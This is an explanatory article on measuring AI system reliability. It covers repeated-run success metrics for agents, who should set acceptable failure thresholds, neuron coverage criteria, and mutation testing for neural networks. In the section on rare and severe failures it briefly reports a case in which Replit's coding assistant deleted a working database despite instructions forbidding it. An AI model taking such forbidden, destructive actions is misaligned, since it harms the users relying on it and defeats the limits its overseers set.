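An agent with a 90% success rate succeeds in all of eight runs only 43% of the time, but it almost always succeeds at least once. How reliable it appears therefore depends on whether the measure requires every run to succeed or just one.

These formulas apply to a single task. On a benchmark, the average success rate doesn't determine either measure, because it matters how the successes are spread across tasks. Two agents with the same average can differ completely:

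| | One run | All of five runs | At least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A has a 50% chance on every task | 50% | 3% | 97% |
| Agent B always solves half the tasks and never the others | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Real agents fall in between. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of a GPT-5 agent on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It always solved about a third of them, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest.

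Bjarnason and colleagues found a similar pattern. With one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run, 52.9% at least once in five runs and 15.5% in all five. If every task had been equally difficult for it, it would have solved about 88% at least once and about 0.5% in all five.

Bjarnason and colleagues estimated these measures by running each task ten times and calculating the results for all possible groups of five runs. If eight of the ten runs succeeded, 56 of the 252 groups contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 22%. Raising the observed 80% to the fifth power would give 33%, but that method overestimates pass^5 on average.

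pass@*k* is relevant only if somebody can tell which attempt succeeded. A proof checker can do this for mathematics, so extra attempts cost only computing time. With an unreliable oracle, extra attempts also give the system more chances to produce a wrong answer that the oracle accepts. For the hotel, pass@8 has no practical meaning, because the agent can't charge a guest eight times and keep the best result.

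### How much do agents vary?

Concern about results varying between runs is older than language-model agents. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) traces it to deep reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. By 2018, researchers in that field had found that variation between training runs made many reported improvements hard to interpret.

An agent's overall score can be steady even when its results on individual tasks vary from run to run. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times on 32 test cases. The overall quality score varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 100. But only 15 cases passed a formal check every time, while one always failed and the other 16 gave mixed results. The overall score is probably reliable enough for ranking agents, but not for a customer who needs the agent to complete one of those 16 tasks.

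The size of the test set also matters, because chance successes and failures tend to cancel out over many questions. In *MemCode* (2026), scores from six repeats of a 1,540-question memory test at temperature zero differed by at most 0.84 percentage points, or 13 questions. Results varied most in a category with only 96 questions. *BuildBench* (2025) found much larger differences for an agent that compiles open-source software, with a success rate of 53.0% ± 6.8 points over three runs.

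Small improvements in published scores can therefore be due to luck. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation on SWE-bench Verified, reliably detecting a two-point difference takes about nine full runs per agent, and a one-point difference about 36. Most of the published scores they discuss come from a single run. Their calculation covers only variation between runs on the same 500 tasks, not the uncertainty from choosing those tasks.

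Results seem to vary more on longer tasks, since runs can diverge at more steps. *ARIA* (2026), an agent that tests the display systems in cars, ran six scenarios five times each. Scenarios with one to three navigation steps gave the same result every time, while those with more than seven were less stable, mainly because some runs hit a limit and ended without a verdict. The agent rarely gave conflicting verdicts about whether a display had a bug.

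Testers need a rule for such unfinished runs before they see the results. If the agent reached its step limit, the run should count as a failure, because a user would have received nothing. If the test computer lost power, the tester can repeat the run. Many cases are less clear, and *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* points out that developers often can't tell whether a failed run reflects a defect, chance or the environment. If the agent's own mistakes cause some of the crashes, repeating every doubtful run makes it look better than it is.

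A language-model judge can add variation of its own. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) made three complete runs of each of two agents, and separately had the judge score the same recorded runs three times. The standard deviations for the two agents were 1.21 and 0.70 points across complete runs, and 0.95 and 0.79 points when only the judging was repeated. Three repeats are too few for a precise comparison, but the judge's contribution was clearly not negligible.

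It is less clear whether better models are more consistent. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two agent benchmarks, with five runs per task. They measured consistency as the average of

(2*p̂* − 1)²

where *p̂* is the share of runs in which the agent solved a given task. The value is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Consistency was low for all the models and had improved little in two years, and smaller models often did as well as larger ones or better. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) found the opposite for agents that speed up programs for graphics processors, where a weaker model's results varied more. The two measures differ in an important way. An agent that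 fails every task gets a perfect score for consistency from Rabanser and colleagues, which may help to explain why small models did well.

### Who should choose the threshold?

The best-known threshold for agents is the 50% success rate in METR's time horizon, which wasn't chosen with users in mind. The horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR expects an agent to succeed half the time. As METR (2026) warns, a horizon of eight hours doesn't mean that a company can hand over a day's work and expect to get it back done. METR adds that some tasks are worth automating only if the success rate is at least 98%.

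METR uses a 50% success rate because it is the easiest level to estimate. It fits an S-shaped curve to the results, with success likely on short tasks and unlikely on long ones. The curve is steepest at 50%, so a small error in the measured success rate changes the estimated task length only slightly. Near 99% the curve is almost flat, so the same precision would take about 25 times as many tasks. METR estimates that a 99% horizon would need around 300 very different tasks for each range of task lengths. Far fewer than 1% of those tasks could be faulty, since even a perfect agent would score 98% if 2% of the tasks were impossible.

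For a system in use, θ should depend on what success and failure are worth. If a correct run saves *b* and a wrong one costs *c*, using the agent pays when *pb* > (1 − *p*)*c*, which means that the threshold is

θ = *c* / (*b* + *c*)

If a correct cancellation saves the hotel $10 and a wrong one costs $90, the agent must succeed at least 90% of the time to break even. If a wrong one costs $990, it must succeed at least 99% of the time. Human review lowers the average cost of a mistake because people catch some mistakes before they do harm. This supports Rabanser and colleagues' recommendation that reliability requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable without supervision.

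Developers shouldn't choose θ alone, because *c* includes losses that other people suffer and understand better. If the hotel counts only its own losses, and not those of a guest who pays for a night twice and spends an afternoon on the phone, *c* is too small and so is θ. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* reports that teams now set acceptable failure rates project by project, without formal criteria. Developers can supply the evidence about what an agent achieves, but the people harmed by its failures, or a regulator acting for them, should have a say in what is good enough. They should also settle the threshold before anyone sees the results, so that a team whose agent scores 88% can't set the threshold at 85% to make it pass.

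### Rare and severe failures

A single θ treats all failures alike, whether the hotel's agent replies too slowly, charges a guest wrongly or deletes every booking for the summer. Rabanser and colleagues cite a real case in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a working database although its instructions forbade it.

They calculate a safety score as 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations. A minor violation has a severity of 0.25 and a serious one a severity of 1. They leave this score out of their overall reliability average because good results elsewhere could hide a small risk of catastrophe. But the safety score is itself an average, so an agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of runs gets the same score, 0.99, as one that commits a serious violation in 1% of runs.

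Averaging is reasonable when the losses are money and the same business bears them all. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10,000 costs $10 per run on average, which the hotel can compare with its savings. Averaging is much harder to justify when the harm is irreversible or falls on someone who gains nothing from the agent. Also, a failure that happens once in a thousand runs has an 82% chance of not appearing in 200 test runs, so the calculated average will usually leave it out.

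Setting a separate threshold for each kind of failure is therefore safer. The hotel could accept slow replies in 10% of runs, wrong charges in 1% and the loss of its bookings in no more than one run in 100,000. Other industries set such limits. Rabanser and colleagues mention a US aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

Repeated runs can't practically show that the agent meets the strictest of these limits, because that would take about 300,000 runs without a single loss. The hotel would do better to withhold the agent's permission to delete more than one booking at a time. Testing can still show that the agent has broken the limit. If it deletes the summer's bookings once in 200 runs, it fails despite the other 199 runs, because an agent within the limit would do this in only about one 200-run test in 500.

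## Does neuron coverage show that a network has been tested enough?

Repeated runs show how a system varies on the inputs a tester has chosen, but not whether the tester left out an important kind of input. For ordinary programs, code coverage gives some warning of such gaps. If no test of a leap-year program runs the branch for years divisible by 400, the tests are incomplete. Code coverage gives no such warning for networks, because almost any input runs all of their code. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), the work behind the tool described earlier, checked this on 15 networks for tasks such as reading digits, steering cars and detecting malware. Ten random inputs ran every line of code for all 15 networks, and for most of them a single input was enough.

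### Counting neurons instead of lines

Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage as a replacement. A neuron in a network is a small calculation. It multiplies the outputs of earlier neurons by weights learned in training, adds the results and applies a simple function to the sum. Testers call a neuron activated if its output exceeds a threshold *t*. The neuron coverage of a set of tests is then

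NC = (neurons whose output exceeds *t* for at least one test) / (all neurons)

With a threshold of 0.75, the ten inputs that ran all the code activated between 0.3% and 33% of the neurons, depending on the network.

The argument for neuron coverage is that each neuron tends to detect a particular feature, such as a nose or a wheel, so a neuron that stays inactive during testing points to a learned rule that nobody has tested. Pei and colleagues imagine a network that distinguishes faces from cars and mistakes a clown for a car because the clown's nose is red. Ordinary test photographs would rarely activate the "nose" and "red" neurons together, but neuron coverage doesn't require that. An ordinary face activates one and a red car the other, so the tests can reach 100% coverage without including a picture of a clown.

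Measured coverage also depends heavily on the threshold. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, measured the coverage of unaltered images on eight networks. The average was 86% with a threshold of 0, 23% with 0.2, 5% with 0.5 and 1% with 0.75. Before applying the threshold, researchers usually rescale the outputs in each layer so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. The most active neuron in a layer therefore always counts as activated, even when the input is random noise.

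### Finer criteria

Later criteria require more than one activation per neuron. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives rules for most of them. Several criteria use the range of outputs each neuron produced on the training data.

| Criterion | What the tests must do | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| *k*-multisection | Reach each of *k* sections of every neuron's training range | Sections reached / (*k* × neurons) |
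| Boundary | Push every neuron below its training minimum and above its training maximum | Limits crossed / (2 × neurons) |
| Strong activation | Push every neuron above its training maximum | Neurons pushed above it / neurons |
| Top-*k* | Put every neuron among the *k* most active in its layer | Neurons that get there / neurons |
| Sign–sign | Show that each neuron can, by itself, switch each neuron in the next layer on or off | Pairs shown / pairs |
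| Surprise | Include inputs at every level of unfamiliarity between two limits | Levels reached / levels |

Suppose a neuron's output ranged from 0 to 8 in training, and three test images produce outputs of 1, 5 and 9. If the tester divides the range into four equal sections, the outputs 1 and 5 fall in two of them, so the neuron's multisection coverage is 50%. The output of 9 is above the range but no output is below it, so the neuron's boundary coverage is also 50%.

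Sign–sign coverage adapts modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a strict criterion for ordinary software. MC/DC requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. In the leap-year rule, the years 2024 and 1900 show this for divisibility by 100. Both are divisible by 4 and neither is divisible by 400, so only that condition differs, and the answer changes. For a network, the tester needs two inputs between which one neuron switches on or off, the others in its layer do not, and a chosen neuron in the next layer also switches. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, prove that this criterion is stronger than neuron coverage. It also takes a lot of computation, because two neighbouring layers of 1,000 neurons each contain a million pairs of neurons to cover, and a set of 5,000 tests offers about 12.5 million pairs of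 inputs to compare.

Surprise adequacy measures how unfamiliar an input is to the network. The tester records the neurons' outputs for that input, called its activation trace, and compares them with the traces of the training data. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes one version that estimates how likely such a trace would be among the training data and another that measures its distance from the training traces. The score has no natural maximum, so to turn it into a coverage measure, the tester chooses a lower and an upper limit and divides the interval into levels. Coverage is the percentage of levels that the tests reach, so if there are ten levels, ten well-chosen images are enough for 100%.

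### An example with four neurons

Suppose a lesion classifier has four neurons and correctly classifies three photographs. One activates neurons 1 and 2, another activates 2 and 3, and the last activates 1 and 3. Neuron coverage is 75%. The tester now considers two more inputs:

| New input | Neurons it activates | Result | Coverage if added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a lesion | 1 and 2 | Misclassified | 75% |
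| Random noise | 4 | Harmless | 100% |

A tester who keeps only inputs that raise neuron coverage will discard an input that exposes a failure without raising coverage, but keep noise that raises it. The remaining tests can then reach full coverage and pass while the network still fails on the discarded input.

The misclassified photograph can activate the same neurons as a correctly classified one because neuron coverage records only whether each neuron's output exceeds a threshold. Suppose the model answers "harmless" when neuron 1 is more active than neuron 2. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.3 then give a different answer from outputs of 0.3 and 0.9, but with a threshold of 0.2, both neurons count as activated in each case. Multisection coverage could distinguish the two cases, unless other photographs had already reached the same sections. This example proves only that an input can reveal a failure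 without increasing coverage. Experiments are needed to show whether this usually happens.

### What full coverage leaves out

Neuron coverage can be easy to achieve. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated close to 100% of the neurons, and reports further unusual behaviour after coverage was complete. So few inputs were probably enough because the threshold for counting a neuron as activated was low. Pei and colleagues used a stricter threshold of 0.75 and found that 10,000 test images of handwritten digits together activated only 58% to 84% of the neurons in three networks.

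A stricter threshold makes the target harder to reach, but reaching it still doesn't show that the tests are adequate. One of the datasets Pei and colleagues used contains PDF files, some of them malicious, and its test files achieved 100% neuron coverage. Yet when DeepXplore altered 2,000 files from the dataset, it found between 789 and 1,253 inputs on which the network under test and its counterparts disagreed. If each altered file is either malicious or harmless, at least one network misclassified each of these inputs.

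### Do tests with higher coverage find more failures?

Several early studies reported that coverage criteria of this kind could detect faults, but most of the failures they found were adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly by software to make a network give a wrong answer. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) found such examples throughout the finely divided space that the criteria define, while natural images were very sparse there. A search for errors can therefore succeed almost anywhere, including in regions that the tests have already covered. Li and colleagues conclude that the reported successes probably came from the search for errors and not from high coverage. The paper is short and preliminary, but the problem it identifies affects much of the later evidence.

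Dong and colleagues found only a limited correlation between coverage and robustness, a network's ability to keep giving the right answer when its input changes slightly. This result is about the quality of networks, so it doesn't directly show whether one set of tests finds more failures than another.

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested on a large scale whether sets of images with higher neuron coverage cause more failures. They added a term to two standard attack methods that rewards the attack for activating neurons more evenly, and varied its weight. This produced 2,095 sets of 100 altered images for eight networks, which read digits, recognised objects or steered cars. For each combination of network, attack and activation threshold (they used four), they calculated the correlation between a set's neuron coverage and the share of its images on which the network failed. Of the 64 combinations,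 two had a strong positive correlation (above 0.7), 33 had a negative correlation, and for eight the correlation could not be calculated. The results were inconsistent even between similar networks. Two digit readers built in the same way, one with 5 layers and one with 10, gave correlations of −0.23 and 0.76 under the same attack and threshold.

The experiment's design explains part of the negative relationship. An attack that must also raise coverage has less freedom to cause errors, and its average success rate fell from 65% without the extra term to 35% at the highest weight. The experiment is good evidence that a tester who deliberately raises coverage can find fewer failures. It is weaker evidence about unaltered photographs, among which sets with high coverage might still contain more failures. The researchers warn against using neuron coverage as a goal when generating tests, but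 they don't call it useless.

Raising coverage caused other problems. Only one result in 64 showed a strong link between higher coverage and more natural-looking images. In another experiment, the researchers took 30 correctly classified images of each digit and altered them to raise coverage by about 40%. The network then classified 45% of them as 8, because images of an 8 activate more neurons than images of most other digits and the alterations had pushed the images toward activating more neurons. Harel-Canada and colleagues also found that DeepXplore and a similar tool had turned many road scenes completely white but kept the original steering angle as the correct answer, even though no driver could work it out from a white image.

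Other comparisons support the same conclusion. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) recounts an earlier study in which a coverage-guided method found defects less effectively than one that searched directly for errors, and also did less to make networks robust. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) used a common tool to compare several coverage criteria and found many of them insensitive to how well a test set detects defects.

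Aghababaeyan and colleagues counted faults instead of failures, using the groups of similar mispredictions described earlier. They calculated the rank correlation between the number of faults a test set revealed and its score on each of seven criteria, including neuron, multisection, boundary and top-*k* coverage and both versions of surprise coverage. Distance-based surprise coverage had no statistically significant correlation with faults for any dataset or model. They concluded that coverage was not a good indicator of fault detection, which agrees with the studies that count raw failures.

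A criterion that is weak on its own might still be useful alongside another. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2020) found that structural criteria, which count the parts of a network that tests exercise, complement non-structural ones such as surprise adequacy. That supports using them together to look for new kinds of input, but not using any of them to decide whether a team can stop testing.

### Measuring whole layers

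One reply is that the early criteria measured the wrong thing. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, argue that splitting neurons into active and inactive discards information, because their outputs are continuous, and that neurons in a layer work together and should not be counted separately. Their own criterion, Neural Coverage or NLC, measures how widely the outputs of a whole layer vary across the tests. For a layer *l* with *m* neurons, it is

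NLC*ₗ* = (1/*m*²) Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ⱼ* |cov(*nᵢ*, *nⱼ*)|

where cov(*nᵢ*, *nⱼ*) is the covariance of two neurons' outputs, which is large when they vary a lot and tend to rise and fall together. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance. The network's score is the sum over its layers. It has no threshold that somebody must choose, and Yuan and colleagues report that it correlates particularly well with a test set's diversity and its ability to reveal faults.

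Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that NLC isn't a coverage criterion, because adding tests can lower it. For example, two inputs that give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10 have a variance of 100. If the tester adds inputs with outputs of 5 and −5, the variance drops to 62.5.

Yuan and colleagues' solution is to ignore any input that would lower the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. If the tester starts with 10 and −10, the score is 100 and the other two inputs are ignored. If the tester starts with 5 and −5, the score is 25, and adding 10 and −10 raises it only to 62.5. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the lowest score was 0.8% to 4.2% below the highest for a set of small photographs, and 7.5% to 10.4% below it for ImageNet. A developer could mistake such a difference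 for an improvement in the tests.

NLC also has no maximum, so a team can't tell from a score of 3 whether it has nearly finished testing. The formula includes every layer, but the last one contributed more than 89% of the total in all the networks that Kim and colleagues examined.

Researchers also dispute the evidence for NLC. Yuan and colleagues altered 1,000 test images without changing the network's answers, and reasoned that a good criterion should score these images below the full set of 10,000 originals. Only NLC did. They took this as a sign that the other criteria respond to the alterations rather than to faults, which is a reasonable suspicion. But Kim and colleagues reply that such images lie closer to the point where the network's answer changes, which may make them useful tests. Of 101 networks in which they deliberately introduced faults, the original images detected 44 and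 the altered images 46. This difference is too small to show that the altered images are better, but it undermines the assumption that they are clearly worse.

Two of the critics, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, had helped devise surprise adequacy, a rival measure, but anyone can check the arithmetic behind the objections about order and the missing maximum. The critics accept that a score like NLC may still help software search for new inputs, which doesn't require a maximum.

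### Coverage in language models

Most of these experiments used image networks, but Ren and colleagues tested seven criteria on transformer language models, the kind behind today's chatbots. Their main results come from BERT, T5 and Llama-2, which have between 110 million and 7 billion parameters and are small and old by the standards of 2026. The researchers averaged each neuron's output over all the words in a text, which could hide a strong reaction to a single word.

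The researchers began with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered copies of each. In one copy, a small change left the model's answer the same, as when "How" became "Htow". In the other, a similar change made the answer wrong, as when "medicine" became "medicwne". Adding the misclassified texts raised Llama-2's boundary coverage from 45% to between 62% and 68%, depending on the type of alteration. On its own, this increase looks like good evidence that coverage detects errors.

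However, the harmless changes had almost the same effect. In models with Llama-2's general design, they raised boundary coverage by 21.6 percentage points, compared with 22.1 for the changes that caused errors. The paper reports that erroneous texts raised scores by an average of 0.32 points more than noisy ones, although one passage gives 0.28 and its table of rounded averages implies about 0.23. In that table, noise raised the scores by 4.6 points on average and errors by 4.8. In repeated sampling, errors raised scores significantly more than noise in 16 of 33 combinations of criterion and model type. The difference is therefore probably real, but it is much too small to help a tester find errors. Yuan and colleagues' original NLC fell every time the researchers added erroneous texts.

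The criteria were better at recognising variety. Ren and colleagues compared the original texts with sets made by altering a small sample of them many times over. A criterion passed if it scored the originals highest, a large set of altered copies next and a smaller set lowest. This happened in 26 of 33 configurations for classification, compared with about one in six expected from random ordering. The test was fairly easy, though, since a person glancing at the copies would also have noticed the repetition.

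In the test for variety of categories, a criterion had to rank 2,500 texts from one category below 5,000 from the same category, and rank those 5,000 below 5,000 texts split evenly between two categories. This happened in 30 of 33 cases. For most of the criteria, the first ranking was nearly guaranteed, because adding texts to a set can't lower its coverage. A measurement by Pei and colleagues helps explain the second. In a network of 268 neurons that reads digits, each image activated about 84 neurons. On average, two images of the same digit shared 74 of these, and images of different digits shared 46. A pair of the same digit therefore covers about 94 neurons (35%), and a pair of different digits about 121 (45%). A tester who has labels can measure the balance of categories more easily by counting the labels, so coverage is more useful for texts that nobody has labelled yet.

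Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide how tests were generated. Software made random changes to 1,000 texts, such as replacing a word with a synonym, until it had produced 10,000 new ones. Without guidance, 1,589 of the new texts (15.89%) made the model give a wrong answer. Guidance by neuron coverage raised the number to 1,604, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Boundary coverage raised it to 1,815 and strong activation to 1,801. All three together raised it to 2,045 (20.45%). By these counts the gain over unguided changes is 4.56 percentage points, although the paper's introduction gives it as 3.35%.

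An increase of more than a quarter could be useful, but coverage may not explain all of it. The guided method kept texts that raised coverage and altered them again, whereas the random method seems to have altered only the original texts. Texts altered several times may cause more errors whatever the reason for keeping them. They are also more likely to have changed in meaning, in which case the model's new answer could be right. A fairer comparison would let the random method keep and alter the same number of texts. The guided method also took up to 265 seconds longer, and the random method could have produced more texts in that time.

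### Why the analogy with code breaks down

Neuron coverage is still often compared with code coverage. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) argues that each statement in a program depends on the one before it, much as each layer of a network depends on the previous layer, and that covering more statements makes testers more likely to find a problem. This link between coverage and finding problems doesn't carry over to networks.

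A test can't reveal a fault in a line of code it doesn't run, so full statement coverage is necessary, though not sufficient, for finding every faulty statement. A network's error usually results from the combined values of many neurons rather than a fault in one place, and each of those neurons may have been active in hundreds of correct answers. Unlike a line that hasn't run, a neuron below the coverage threshold has still produced an output, which affects the neurons that follow unless it is exactly zero.

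A programmer can also work out how to test an uncovered branch by reading its condition. If the condition requires the year to be divisible by 400, for example, the programmer can test 2000. An inactive neuron has no such readable condition. Software can search for an input that activates it, but the result may be an image that no camera would take. Testers may be unable to tell whether the neuron needs a test or has no role on real photographs.

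Like code coverage, neuron coverage can't reveal what a system is missing. A pedestrian detector that never learned to recognise wheelchair users can reach 100% coverage without a single wheelchair in the tests. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) adds that high coverage may only mean that the test set has the same biases as the training set. Test photographs from the same sunny city as the training photographs will activate the features that the detector learned, but they can't show how it performs in snow.

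### What a correlation would prove

If a future study finds that test sets with higher coverage do reveal more failures, the size of the sets could be the whole explanation. If a model is wrong on 5% of images, random test sets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 images will reveal about 5, 50 and 500 failures. Their neuron coverage might be 60%, 75% and 85%, since more images activate more neurons. Coverage and failures rise together, but the tester would have done just as well by counting the images. Researchers therefore need to compare sets of equal size.

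Adversarial inputs can create a similarly misleading link between coverage and errors. The alterations push neurons to unusual values and also cause errors, so coverage and the number of errors rise together even if the unusual values don't cause the errors. The harmless alterations in Ren and colleagues' experiment are a good control for this. Kim and colleagues also recommend using a greater variety of faults, including ordinary mispredictions and the mistakes developers make when they build and train networks.

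A missing correlation can also mislead. If every test set in a study activates between 99% and 100% of the neurons, coverage hardly varies, which leaves little for failures to correlate with. That would show the criterion is useless at that threshold, but a stricter threshold might work better.

A more convincing experiment would give two testers the same unlabelled photographs and let each label 1,000 of them. One would choose photographs that raise coverage and the other would choose at random. If the first tester repeatedly found more distinct faults, on several networks and with natural photographs, coverage would be worth using to choose tests. Testers still couldn't use it to decide when to stop, because a carmaker whose tests activate 95% of a detector's neurons doesn't know whether the detector will miss one pedestrian in a hundred or one in a million.

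## What other measures of test adequacy are there, and do they work?

A carmaker can measure how thorough its tests are without looking at neurons. It can count how many deliberately introduced faults the tests detect, measure how varied the test images are, or check which combinations of weather, light and road they include. Agent developers have proposed similar counts of the tools an agent uses and the paths it takes.

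### Introducing faults into a learned model

Mutation testing of ordinary software changes one small piece of code at a time. *DeepMutation* (2018) adapted the idea to neural networks by changing the training data, the training program or the finished model. For example, a tester can give some training photographs the wrong label, remove a layer from the network or add random noise to the weights. Changing the data or the training program requires training a new model for every mutant, but changing a finished model's weights does not.

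DeepCrime, a later tool, makes only changes that require retraining. According to *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024), its 24 types of change come from 793 real faults. The changes include deleting part of the training data, training for fewer rounds and removing a layer's activation function.

A mutation score needs a rule for when a test set kills a mutant. If one changed answer were enough, a large test set would kill nearly every mutant. *DeepMutation* therefore scores each class separately. A mutant of a digit reader can count for up to ten points, one for each digit where the answer changes on at least one test image.

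Randomness in training causes a further problem. *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (2023) points out that a mutant may answer differently from the original only because somebody trained the network again. Jahangirova and Tonella therefore compare groups of trained copies. In their criterion, as *TopoMap* (2025) describes it, the accuracy of the mutated copies must differ from that of the original copies by a statistically significant amount, and the effect must be neither negligible nor small. Cohen's *d* measures the size of the effect:

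*d* = (difference between the two means) / (standard deviation of the copies)

By convention, an effect below 0.5 is small or negligible.

Suppose a tester trains ten copies of a lesion classifier, then ten more with wrong labels on 5% of the training photographs, and runs all twenty on the same test set:

| | Accuracy of the ten copies (%) | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.0, 93.4, 92.8, 93.1, 93.3, 92.9, 93.2, 93.0, 93.5, 92.8 | 93.1 | 0.245 |
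| Mutant | 92.7, 93.1, 92.5, 92.8, 93.0, 92.6, 92.9, 92.7, 93.2, 92.5 | 92.8 | 0.245 |

If the tester compared one copy of each, the mutated copy would score higher in 16 of the 100 possible pairs. With all twenty copies, *d* is 0.3/0.245, or about 1.2, and a standard *t*-test gives a *p*-value of about 1.3%, so the test set kills the mutant.

On a second test set, with easier photographs, the means might differ by only 0.1 points with the same spread. The *p*-value is then 37%, and the mutant survives. Training 100 copies of each would lower the *p*-value to about 0.4%, but the effect size *d* would still be only 0.41, so the mutant would survive. Without the condition on effect size, a tester could kill almost any mutant by training enough copies.

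*A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) found that two testers with the same program, data and test set can still reach opposite verdicts by chance, because they trained different copies. In the example, if the true means and spread are those in the table, about one in four repetitions with twenty newly trained copies would fail to kill the mutant. The paper recommends asking how likely a test set is to kill a mutant instead of whether it does.

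A full score would mean that the tests can distinguish every listed mutant from the original, so the choice of mutants matters. *muPRL* (2024), a method for programs that learn by trial and error, leaves out mutants that fail in more than 90% of their training environments, because almost any test would kill them and inflate the score. It also leaves out mutants whose changes have no visible effect even on the training data, since they probably behave like the original.

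Some evidence suggests that tests made to kill one artificial fault can also kill others. The tool in *DeepMetis* (2021) adds generated inputs to a weak test set to kill certain mutants. In 82% of runs, on average across two models, the enlarged test sets also killed mutants that the tool had not used. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the tests detect real mistakes, as developers need them to.

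### Do artificial faults resemble real ones?

In ordinary software, tests that kill more mutants also tend to detect more real faults. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, looked for a similar link in neural networks. They collected 86 real faults with their repairs, made mutants of the repaired versions and trained five copies of everything. For each test input *t*, they calculated the share of copies in which the repaired model was right and the mutated one wrong (*m*ₜ), and the same share for the real fault (*f*ₜ). They then calculated two measures of resemblance:

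coupling = Σ min(*m*ₜ, *f*ₜ) / Σ *m*ₜ

overlap = Σ min(*m*ₜ, *f*ₜ) / Σ max(*m*ₜ, *f*ₜ)

Suppose three photographs expose a mutant with probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and the real fault with probabilities of 0.6, 0 and 0.4. The smaller probabilities for each photograph add up to 0.4. Coupling is this sum divided by the mutant's total, 0.4/0.6, or 67%, so most of what exposes the mutant also exposes the fault. Overlap is the same sum divided by the total of the larger probabilities, 0.4/1.2, or 33%. It is lower because it also counts what exposes the fault but not the mutant.

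For most of DeepCrime's types of change, the median coupling was above 50%, and the best reached about 60%. The median overlap was only 15% to 25%. DeepMutation++, which alters finished models, did worse on both measures. DeepCrime had the highest median overlap for 64 of the 86 faults, though the researchers counted ties in its favour.

Some of this resemblance probably comes from borderline photographs rather than from the faults. Even two copies of a correct program disagree about such photographs, which raises the figures for both the mutant and the real fault.

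The same researchers later trained a network to predict how DeepCrime's changes would alter a model's weights, so that a tester could make similar mutants without retraining (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, *TensorMutation*, 2026). On 12 real faults, the median overlap was 0.181 for the predicted changes, 0.130 for DeepCrime and 0.058 for DeepMutation++. Random changes of the same size as the predicted ones reached 0.117, almost as much as DeepCrime. DeepCrime came closer to the real fault than the random changes did in seven of the ten cases where the scores weren't all zero. Twelve faults are too few to show that DeepCrime's mutants are no more realistic than random changes, but the result weakens the argument that changes modelled on real mistakes must behave like them.

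Low overlap can also mean that a mutant is too mild. If a real fault makes 100 answers wrong and a mutant makes 10 wrong, their overlap can't exceed 10%. For four of the faults, Ahmed and colleagues estimate that the real fault did roughly 4 to 120 times as much damage as DeepCrime's mutants. DeepCrime avoids mutants that are trivial to kill, which makes sense for challenging a test set but not for imitating a severe fault.

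*Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and colleagues, 2026) found that how hard a mutant is to kill is largely unrelated to how closely it resembles the real fault. About a fifth to a quarter of mutants were above the median on both measures, and a quarter would be expected if the two were unrelated.

Retraining is slow. Analysing DeepCrime's mutants of one small digit reader took more than 123 hours, compared with less than 49 minutes for DeepMutation++. Changing finished weights avoids retraining, but *MuFF* (2025) notes that applying the same type of change to the same model can produce mutants with significantly different scores.

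Ahmed, Makedonski and colleagues tried to save time by dropping the settings that rarely produced mutants that were both hard to kill and realistic. This cut one set of mutants from 4,939 to 2,194 and raised the share with both qualities from 22.1% to 26.6%. By these figures, the number of such mutants fell from about 1,090 to about 580, so the method discarded nearly half of the mutants it was meant to keep.

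### Measuring the variety of the inputs

A tester who can't afford to retrain a model, or has no access to its inner workings, can still look at the test images. If two photographs are nearly identical, the second will probably reveal little that the first did not. Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared three measures of variety and recommend geometric diversity. They pass each image through VGG16, an existing image network, and record the outputs of one of its layers as a list of numbers called features. After rescaling each feature to run from 0 to 1, they calculate

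*G* = det(*V* *V*ᵀ)

where each row of the table *V* holds the features of one image, *V*ᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, and det is the determinant. Geometrically, *G* is the square of the volume that the images' feature lists span.

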